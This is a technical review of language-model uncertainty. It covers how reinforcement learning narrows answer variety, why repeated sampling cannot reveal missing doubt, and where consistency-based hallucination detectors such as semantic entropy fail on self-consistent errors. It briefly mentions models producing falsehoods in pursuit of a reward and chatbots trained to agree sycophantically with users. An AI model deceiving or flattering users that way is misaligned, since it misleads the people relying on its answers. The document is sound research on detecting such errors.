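Rewarding a model for correct answers during training could make it repeat errors. Suppose the model can't distinguish between two kinds of question, and the right answer is A for 60% of the questions and B for the other 40%. If it gives A in 60% of samples and B in 40%, it is right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. If it always gives A, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favors always giving A, which makes the model wrong in every sample on 40% of the questions. By contrast, the logarithmic penalty used to train base models is lowest when the model assigns 60% probability to A and 40% to B. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which limits the shift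 toward always giving A.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, come closest to observing this narrowing in wrong answers. They drew 256 samples per question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on test questions rose from 62.6% to 74.8%. Entropy, a measure of how varied the samples are, fell at every level of difficulty. On training questions that the original model had never solved, the average success rate rose by only half a percentage point, so any narrowing there must have been almost entirely among wrong answers.

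The narrowing can spread from one question to another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. During training, the models gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than the original models gave in the same number of samples. When every attempt at a question is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the question has no direct effect on the weights. This suggests that training on other questions reduced the variety.

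The same feature of the method can prevent training from correcting a repeated error. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that penalizing a high-probability token in a wrong output tends to spread the probability over alternatives, as correcting a repeated error requires. But under the method that Song and colleagues used, the penalty applies only if at least one attempt at the question succeeds, so it does not apply to a self-consistent error, where every attempt fails.

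#### Narrower reasoning can also be better reasoning

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined the steps that lead to an answer. They compared versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B that had learned from a stronger model's solutions with the same versions after further reinforcement learning. From each of 200 partial solutions to competition problems, they sampled 128 continuations and grouped them by meaning. After reinforcement learning, the largest group's share rose by 3 percentage points for Qwen and 7 for Gemma, and the average number of groups fell by about two for Qwen and eight for Gemma. All the partial solutions came from correct answers, as Althoubi points out, so the result doesn't directly measure how often wrong final answers coincide.

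In an experiment with mazes, Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of them before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. When the software blocked all moves into walls, the earlier version solved 62.6% and the later one only 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid illegal moves but had also made it less likely to try different legal routes. The later version was better at backing out of dead ends. In mathematics, reinforcement learning also made models from all four families tested more likely to recover when the researchers inserted an irrelevant step.

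*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall in variety can therefore mean that training has removed errors, redundant wording or valid ways of solving a problem, and that overall entropy can't distinguish these cases. One way to look for the last of these is to count the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those shares match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may come from very few problems.

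Kim and colleagues also found evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make a model repeat the answers it already gave most often. Training the original 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Training it on correct solutions from the version trained with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by 11.6 points, which suggests that those solutions were better.

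Some of the narrowing also seems avoidable. Song and colleagues tested one reward that favored answers the model had rarely given and another that penalized repetition within a batch of attempts. Both kept the answers more varied than standard training did, and both improved accuracy in most tests.

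## Why can sampling not reveal uncertainty the model does not represent?

Samples depend only on the model's answer distribution and random numbers, so they can't reveal doubt that the distribution doesn't contain. If training turns a 60–40 split between two answers into 95–5, ten samples will usually include the less likely answer once or not at all. Drawing more samples would measure the 95% more precisely, but it wouldn't show that the split was once more even.

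### What samples can tell about the truth

To make this precise, take a set of questions that the user can't tell apart and pick one at random. Let A be its correct answer, D the model's answer distribution for it, and S₁ to Sₙ the sampled answers. D can carry information about A, because training fitted the weights to text that reflects the world. But the software draws each sample from D with fresh random numbers and never consults A. For a given D, the probability of the samples is therefore

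P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A, D) = D(S₁) · D(S₂) · … · D(Sₙ)

The correct answer doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this is also the probability of the samples given D alone. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | D, S₁, …, Sₙ) = P(A | D) · P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A, D) / P(S₁, …, Sₙ | D) = P(A | D)

because the top and bottom of the fraction are equal. Someone who already knows the answer distribution learns nothing about the correct answer from the samples.

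In practice the user doesn't know D, and samples are useful for estimating it. The data-processing inequality covers this case:

I(A; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ I(A; D)

I denotes mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. As n grows, the left side approaches the right side but never exceeds it, which is why accuracy in the earlier two-option example stopped at 75%.

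*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the inequality to the whole path from prompt to output. The model turns the prompt into an internal representation, then turns that representation into text. Each step can lose information about the correct output, but neither can add any. The same limit applies to anything computed from the text, such as an extracted answer, and to a vote over several samples, since they all come from the same prompt and weights.

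Majumdar also defines a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt could in principle resolve. For arithmetic it is 100%, because the question determines the answer, so any loss happens inside the model. For a medical diagnosis it may be much lower if the prompt leaves out a test result. Retrieved documents and tools can raise the ceiling because they add to what the model receives, but another sample cannot, because the prompt stays the same.

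Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. A model that receives only the question has the same answer distribution in both. An honest model would have to state the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. If ε is below one half, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no single distribution can satisfy both requirements.

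This proof assumes the weights are the same in both worlds. If the study existed and the training text included it, the weights might differ, and so might the answers. Samples would then carry some information about whether the study exists, but only as much as training had put into the answer distribution.

### Two coins with the same forecast

An answer distribution can contain uncertainty without showing what kind it is. Suppose two people each forecast the toss of a coin. Ana has examined her coin and knows it is fair. Ben knows his is a trick coin, but not whether it has two heads or two tails, and he considers both equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 50%. Ana's uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from real randomness, while Ben's is epistemic because looking at the coin would remove it.

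Their forecasts differ once they have to predict two tosses of the same coin:

| Two tosses | Ana | Ben | Two independent draws from either 50–50 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A joint prediction gives a probability to each combination of outcomes, as in Ana's and Ben's columns. Repeated sampling produces the last column in both cases, because it multiplies the single-toss probabilities. Even ten thousand samples would not distinguish Ana from Ben, because each sample is a guess about the same single toss. Watching the coin land twice would provide new evidence.

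The difference matters for decisions. Ben should be willing to pay to see one toss, because he could then win every later bet on the same coin, while Ana would gain nothing from seeing one. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) proves more generally that a predictor can score very well on single outcomes and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas sufficiently good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

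The same ambiguity arises with language models when a question has several acceptable answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model's answers might split between two teams because the question doesn't name the sport, or because the model hasn't learned the fact. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), uncertainty scores work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. If a question has N equally good answers, a model that has learned them all may give each a probability of 1/N, which can look like missing knowledge. Ambiguity can also make a model look certain if its answers all follow one reading of the question. When a question has exactly one right answer, a user can attribute an even split to the model's limitations.

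Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on what someone can find out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a fair coin toss becomes more predictable to an observer who knows the coin's full physical state, and defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce. For a language model, the experiment may be adding context to the prompt, and its value is the expected drop in the entropy of the answers. If the model is split 50–50 between two answers and naming the sport in the prompt leaves only one, the gain is one bit. Drawing another sample doesn't change the distribution, so its gain by this measure is zero.

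### Networks that make joint predictions

An ordinary neural network gives a probability for each outcome separately, and multiplying these probabilities treats the outcomes as independent. Osband and colleagues' epistemic neural network has an extra input, the epistemic index z, which the software draws at random. It keeps the same z for all the outcomes in a joint prediction, multiplies their probabilities, and then averages over many values of z:

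P(y₁, …, yₖ) = average over z of [p(y₁ | x₁, z) · … · p(yₖ | xₖ, z)]

To represent Ben's beliefs, the network could predict with certainty heads when z is positive and tails when it is negative. The probability of two heads would then be ½ × (1 × 1) + ½ × (0 × 0), or one half. To represent Ana's, it would predict 50–50 whatever z was, so the probability of two heads would be one quarter.

Osband and colleagues tested a design called an epinet, a small network attached to a large one. The epinet receives z and some of the large network's internal features, and its output is added to the large network's output. One part of the epinet stays fixed during training and makes the predictions vary with z from the start. Training adjusts the other part so that the predictions fit the data for every likely z. Ideally, the variation disappears where the data determine the answer and remains where they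 don't.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, an image classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks. It used fewer parameters than two of those networks combined, and its predictions for single images were about as good as they were without the epinet.

It is less clear how well epinets work in large language models. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, report that most tests of epinets had used simple classification tasks and models of at most 100 million parameters, and that epinets had limited success elsewhere. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) later applied them to another small language model to help choose training examples.

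Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the second answer after seeing the first, and the researchers measure how much the first one helps. For an answer y, their measure is

V(y) = p(y) · [p(y again | y seen once) − p(y)]

For heads, Ana's forecast gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5), or 0, and Ben's gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, V(y) is the variance of the true probability of y over the questions that the model can't distinguish. For Ben, the true probability is either 0 or 1, and its variance is 0.25.

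Both answers in a pair must come from the real process, for example from two human experts who label the same picture. The model's own samples can't replace them, because two draws from its answer distribution are independent by construction and would teach it that the first answer never helps predict the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) describes a related method with the same requirement and calls this the method's main limitation.

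### Putting an answer in the prompt

Even without training on pairs, a language model can make a kind of joint prediction, because each new token depends on all the earlier text. Putting one answer in the prompt shows how far the model's prediction moves towards it. A single observed "heads" should move the prediction to heads if the model's uncertainty resembles Ben's, but leave it at 50–50 if it resembles Ana's. Ordinary repeated sampling does not test for this shift because every run starts from the original prompt.

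Ahdritz and colleagues first tried this on a model of about 100 million parameters that they had trained on artificial yes-or-no questions. For half of the question types, they chose each answer at random once and kept it. For the other half, they drew a new random answer every time the question appeared. A marker at the start of the question showed which kind it was. In their examples, the trained model initially gave both answers nearly equal probability. When they added an answer to the prompt, the prediction moved towards it on questions with a fixed answer but not on the others.

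The prediction changed regardless of whether the added answer was right. So even a perfect version of this test would show only that there is something to learn, not what the correct answer is.

Ahdritz and colleagues then tested LLaMA models from 2023 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. They looked at tokens where a small model was uncertain and used a larger model to label the kind of uncertainty. They labeled it epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, and aleatoric if the larger model was also uncertain.

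For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they built a prompt containing a copy of the text followed by that token, a marker to separate documents, and then the original text. They measured the entropy of the new prediction for each prompt and kept the lowest value. A low value meant that at least one added token had made the prediction much more certain.

This test distinguished the two labels with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's original entropy. The signal was real but weak, and it was sensitive to the setup. In one comparison, removing the marker between the documents lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. On Pythia, another family of open models, the test's AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54, no better than that of the original entropy. The labels were imperfect because Ahdritz and colleagues counted anything the larger model didn't know as aleatoric.

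Later chatbots pose a further difficulty, because training may have made them more likely to agree with whatever a user suggests. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) studies how such conformity varies with a model's epistemic uncertainty. A shift towards the suggested answer could reflect either uncertainty or a trained tendency to agree, so a test on a chatbot would have to separate the two.

### When the doubt is missing

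If a model gives 99% of its probability to a false answer, ten samples will be unanimous about 90% of the time. A hundred samples will contain one different answer on average, but the same would be true if the 99% answer were correct.

Joint predictions can't reveal the missing doubt either. In Johnson and colleagues' formula, the probability of seeing the same answer again can't exceed 1, so when p(y) is 0.99, V(y) is at most 0.99 × 0.01, about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for Ben. V(y) can indicate substantial doubt about the answer only if the model assigns that answer a lower probability.

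An ensemble can reveal some uncertainty that a single network does not represent, because separately trained networks can disagree where one network is certain, but it can miss errors that the networks share. The usual measure of their disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If half the networks are certain of heads and half of tails, the average prediction has an entropy of one bit and each individual prediction has none, so the disagreement is one bit. If all the networks give 99% to the same false answer, the disagreement is zero.

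Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando conclude in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) that an ensemble measures "disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones". They also show that the disagreement among M networks can't exceed log M. If five networks are each certain of a different birthday for a stranger, their disagreement is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, while complete ignorance over 365 possible days would be 8.5 bits. For a single network the limit is log 1, or zero, so by this measure one model has no epistemic uncertainty, however varied its samples are.

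Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, then added photographs of house numbers to the test. None of the networks had a correct category for the house numbers, but they did not disagree systematically more on these than on familiar kinds of pictures.

Networks in an ensemble can make the same error because they share a design. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble on artificial data from a curve that changed rapidly in one region, where the data had hardly any noise. Regularization, a technique that favors simpler functions, kept the networks from following the curve. Their predictions in that region were wrong but similar, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The networks also treated the gap between their predictions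 and the data as noise, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high.

More data doesn't necessarily correct this. Johnson and colleagues found that an ensemble trained on many examples could converge with high confidence on a wrong solution when the true pattern didn't fit its assumptions. *DEUP* (2021) likewise notes that the variance among networks doesn't capture a failure they all share. Disagreement in an ensemble is still a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

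### Are sample frequencies beliefs?

Researchers who treat the spread of a model's answers as its uncertainty rely on an assumption they often leave unstated. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call it sampling faithfulness. It is the assumption that, at the temperature in use, the probability that the model generates an answer equals its credence in that answer, meaning the probability it assigns to the answer being correct. This must hold for every answer.

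The assumption includes the temperature because sample frequencies that match the model's credences at one temperature generally won't match them at another. Sampling faithfulness also doesn't make the credences accurate, since a model could have 99% credence in a falsehood and produce it in 99% of samples.

Nobody can observe credences directly, so Matta and colleagues tested whether the sampled frequencies could come from any coherent set of beliefs. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. They drew 16 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and used agreement among them as the measure of confidence.

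One test compared questions that require two facts with easier versions that supply the first. For example, the full question might ask when the composer of *Boléro* died, and the easier one when Maurice Ravel died. Matta and colleagues reason that confidence should be at least as high on the easier question, because answering the full one also requires identifying Ravel. It was lower on 31% of the questions. They say that either the model's credences are incoherent or the frequencies of its sampled answers don't faithfully reflect them, and that in both cases the frequencies can't serve as coherent probabilities.

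Some of these drops have other possible explanations. Suppose a model is almost certain that Debussy composed *Boléro* and that he died in 1918. It would answer the full question, when the composer of *Boléro* died, with high confidence, and could coherently be less confident about when Ravel died. The question about Ravel is guaranteed to be easier only if the model has the composer right.

Chance could also explain many of the drops. If the model's true agreement were 80% on both versions of a question, 16 samples of each would still show lower agreement on the easier version about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops were substantial, which chance explains less well, but the 31% figure alone doesn't establish incoherence.

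The results for reworded questions are more convincing. Asking for the same fact in two ways changed the model's confidence by 0.16 on average. In a smaller check of nine other models, the average spread across rewordings was between 0.25 and 0.68. Across six models, the spread grew from 0.44 with four samples per question to 0.51 with sixteen, although random error should shrink with more samples. If two wordings mean the same thing but produce an answer at different frequencies, those frequencies can't both equal a single credence in that answer.

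Even so, agreement was the most useful of the three confidence measures they compared. On short factual questions, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, versus 0.56 for the model's stated confidence and 0.60 for its probability of calling its own answer true. So agreement can be a useful score even if it isn't a coherent probability.

### Does longer reasoning add information?

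A model that reasons for longer can find answers it would otherwise miss, which doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. The question 3,847 × 6,296 already determines its answer, so the inequality allows a model to be certain and right. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that the inequality limits the available information but doesn't identify which computation will use it.

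If a model starts checking each carrying step in a multiplication, its probability of giving the correct product might rise from 30% to 95%. The longer reasoning improves the distribution its answers are drawn from, which drawing more samples can't do.

Matta and colleagues tested a simple version of this on Llama-3-8B by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt:

| | Without the request | With the request |
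|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Gap between confidence in a two-step question and the product of confidence in its steps | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Spread of confidence across rewordings | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Reasoning improved the first two measures but barely affected sensitivity to wording. These results come from one small model and 200 questions per task.

Reasoning can't replace a missing observation. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) considers software that diagnoses why a pupil makes algebra mistakes. For example, a pupil who answers 4 when asked for 2² may have squared the number or doubled it. The paper proves that a reasoning chain based only on the question and the pupil's answer adds no information about which the pupil did. Asking for 3² would help, because squaring gives 9 and doubling gives 6. The paper notes that this result doesn't mean longer reasoning must make a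 model overconfident.

Reading the reasoning chains can also reveal errors that counting final answers misses. The earlier proof still applies if D is the distribution of complete texts rather than final answers, but few readers could work out everything that distribution implies about the truth, so reading a chain can help. A reader who spots a wrong multiplication is using knowledge of arithmetic as an outside check.

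### What the answers leave out

A model may also represent doubt internally without expressing it in its answers. Majumdar's inequality allows for this, because information can be lost between the internal representation and the text. Ahdritz and colleagues found some evidence of this in language models. Classifiers they trained on a small model's activations predicted a larger model's certainty much better than the small model's own entropy did.

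Mason and Anand detected unreliable answers with an AUROC of 0.76 using the entropy of a model's token probabilities, which a reader of the text doesn't see. Combinations of features from the text, such as length and hedging, never exceeded 0.70. However, token entropy is a property of the output distribution, so enough samples could in principle estimate it. The result therefore shows that a single answer leaves out information about its reliability, but it doesn't show that the model has uncertainty that sampling can't reveal.

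### When scatter is informative

If a model is calibrated, as many base models were, the spread of its samples carries information about the truth, and confident errors are rare. The proof allows this, because it rules out only further information from samples once the model's answer distribution is known. But the samples can't show that the model is calibrated, because testing calibration requires questions with known answers.

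Johnson and colleagues point out that a calibrated predictor can be far from the true probability in every case if it averages over cases it can't distinguish. For example, if half of a large set of trick coins have two heads and half have two tails, a forecast of 50% heads is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but off by 50 percentage points for each coin.

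## What do consistency-based hallucination detectors catch and miss?

A hallucination detector scores each answer, or each sentence of a long answer, and flags the suspicious ones. Consistency-based detectors sample the model repeatedly and treat an answer as more suspicious the more the samples differ in meaning. They don't need a database of facts, and many need only the model's text, so those work even when the model's weights and probabilities are private. But they can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because they measure only disagreement among samples.

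### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced an early detector of this kind for long answers such as biographies. Its premise is that a model that has learned about a subject will state the same facts in each sample, while invented facts will vary and may contradict one another. For example, a model is likely to continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer" nearly every time, but it could continue "John Smith is a" with many different professions.

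The method has three steps:

1. The model writes the answer that the user wants to check. Manakul and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for this.
2. The model answers the same prompt several more times. They drew 20 samples at a temperature of 1.
3. The software compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples and averages the results.

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of a model's first answer with other samples from the same model, and it does this in five ways. The easiest to follow asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averages the results. If the first answer gives a birthplace that three of 20 samples support, and the other 17 get a "no", that sentence scores 17/20, or 0.85. The other four use a classifier trained to recognize contradictions, a measure of similarity between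 sentences, multiple-choice questions about the text, and a simple model of word frequencies in the samples.

SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences and judged only 27% accurate. SelfCheckGPT distinguished true sentences from false ones considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

This test probably favored the method, because many of the passages were completely made up, and a model that invents a whole biography has many details that can vary between samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) later tested the yes-or-no version on short factual questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and reported AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.76.

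### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy mainly for answers of a sentence or less. The software samples ten answers at a temperature of 1 and groups them by meaning in the way described earlier. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of samples in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. Another version weights samples by their token probabilities, but simple counting worked about as well.

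Suppose two models each answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Second model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model's ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, so their entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. The second model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, so its entropy is zero. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, when every answer is different. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first model, even though three of its answers were right, and pass the second.

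Semantic entropy uses more information than the agreement share. If the first model's four minority answers had all been different, the share would still have been 0.6, but the entropy would have been 1.23. When all the answers agree, this advantage disappears, because the share is always 1 and the entropy always 0.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six models from 2023, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The method's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of exact wordings, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

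Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the entropy of those answers and the original claim together. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

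#### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Drawing ten samples for every question takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training requires ten samples per question, but the correct answers don't need to be known. After that, the classifier needs only one answer, and it can even make a prediction before the model has written anything.

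On new kinds of questions, these probes detected errors better than similar classifiers trained directly on whether answers were right, but they were less accurate than drawing the ten samples. Like sampling, they miss errors that the model always repeats, since even a perfect prediction of the entropy would be low for those errors.

### What the original claim covered

Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. They excluded errors a model has learned from false training data, systematic reasoning failures, and falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

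But their tests counted every kind of error, so they regard the measured AUROC as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also concluded that confabulations were a main kind of error, because semantic entropy outperformed the classifier on activations, which could in principle detect other kinds too. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have been bad at detecting all kinds of errors. Counting the errors that don't vary across samples is more informative.

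### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan and colleagues classified the wrong answers that nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, gave to trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). They took each model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

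Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. If this trend continues, consistency-based detectors will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

How many samples agree on a wrong answer depends on the temperature. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 90% and the right one 10% at a temperature of 1. Fifteen samples would all be wrong about 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong token rises to 98.8%, and all 15 would be wrong about 83% of the time.

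Using a stricter criterion, Li and colleagues found a smaller but still substantial group of repeated errors. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations had nearly identical wording across ten runs. For example, when asked the color of the Denver Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, the model answered "Orange" every time, although the team wore white.

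#### How far detection falls

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of errors, each mixed with an equal number of right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
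| Classifier on activations, trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Classifier on activations, trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The drop in semantic entropy's performance follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, none can have higher entropy than a right answer. Suppose 8% of the right answers have nonzero entropy. A random pair of a right and a wrong answer then ties 92% of the time, and the right answer has the higher entropy in the other 8%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.46. The results for the other detectors are more informative because those detectors also got worse, even though they don't use agreement among samples.

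If the AUROCs for self-consistent and inconsistent errors are computed with the same set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is their average, weighted by how common each kind of error is. With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, it would be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. A detector can therefore have a respectable overall AUROC and still fail completely on one kind of error.

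### Errors tied to a strong association

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by how the model produced them instead of by whether they varied. The paper calls it an associated hallucination when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the city is strongly associated with him in the training text. If the model has no information about a Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

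The researchers asked the model about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To tell associated errors from other errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the later parts of the model's computation and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They labeled an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for right answers.

With five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, a consistency score detected unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.84 and associated ones with an AUROC of 0.62. The figures were nearly the same for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The labels don't depend on whether the samples agree, so this drop isn't built into the definition, unlike the one in Tan and colleagues' test. The drop also fits the earlier experiment with invented people, in which stronger associations made detectors worse.

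Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, but they were concentrated among well-known people. In the group with the most Wikipedia page views, the model answered 52% of questions correctly and gave associated hallucinations on 14% and unassociated ones on 34%. So for the people users are most likely to ask about, nearly 30% of the errors were the kind that is harder to detect, compared with about 1% in the group with the fewest views.

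### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, one false claim can also make later false claims harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the 10,900 claims that directly followed another false claim than on the 2,858 that came first in a series.

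Chakrabarti attributes this to the model continuing from whatever is already in the text. For example, once a biography has put a chemist at the wrong university, a matching false statement about the chemist's colleagues may become the obvious continuation. The model's token probabilities were spread out at the first false claim, but the spread halved within one token.

These entropy figures cover only false claims. They show that the warning signal weakens, but measuring how many more errors a detector would miss also requires the entropy of true claims at the same points in the text.

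### Questions with several right answers

Consistency-based detectors can also flag right answers, because a model can look unsure when a question has several good answers. Li and colleagues found cases of this in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. One question asked for a reason South Carolina gave for seceding from the United States. LLaMA3-8B's low-temperature answer, the preservation of slavery, matched the reference. Of the nine other samples, six mentioned slavery and three mentioned states' rights. Even if the software grouped all six together, the entropy would be 0.64, above the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example.

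Some of these false alarms come from differences in detail. When asked the name of the border between India and Pakistan, Mistral-7B sometimes answered "the Line of Control" and sometimes added that the border has another name outside Kashmir. The longer answer implies the shorter one, but not the reverse, so a test that requires implication in both directions treats them as different answers.

The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT has a similar problem with long answers. It checks whether a sample supports a sentence, so a true detail that the other samples leave out can get the same score as one they contradict. Farquhar and colleagues' method of asking a specific question about each claim avoids this, as long as the question has only one right answer.

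### What a small sample can miss

A model that gives the same answer ten times may still give other answers fairly often. The formula used earlier for test questions without errors also limits the combined probability of all the answers that haven't appeared. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after ten matching samples is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. It falls to 18% after 15 samples, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. Five matching samples don't rule out an even split between two answers, since a model with that split would produce five matching samples one time in 16.

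In the Australia example, the second model could answer Canberra a quarter of the time and still answer Sydney in all ten samples in about 6% of runs. More samples would expose this kind of error.

#### Using the probabilities of unseen answers

Token probabilities can reveal some of the uncertainty that the samples miss, without more sampling. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers sampled and subtracts the total from 1. In the paper's example, a model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica is and answers "vatican" in one sample and "vatican city" in another. It starts with "vatican" 80% of the time, then stops in 60% of those cases and adds "city" in the other 40%. The two answers therefore have probabilities of 48% (0.8 × 0.6) and 32% (0.8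 × 0.4), which leaves 20% for answers that were not sampled.

That 20% is an upper limit on the probability of a different answer, because it includes other wordings of the same answer, such as "in Vatican City". On 500 trivia questions with the model Falcon-40B-Instruct, the measure detected errors about as well as the entropy of exact wordings did. It worked almost as well with one sample as with several, whereas semantic entropy calculated by counting is always zero for one sample.

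In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) combine the counts and the probabilities. They average the entropies of all the distributions over meanings that could have produced the samples, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. A few matching answers therefore produce a low estimate instead of exactly zero. Token probabilities rule out some of these distributions. For example, if "Paris" has a probability of 60% and "It's Paris" 30%, all other meanings together can have at most 10%.

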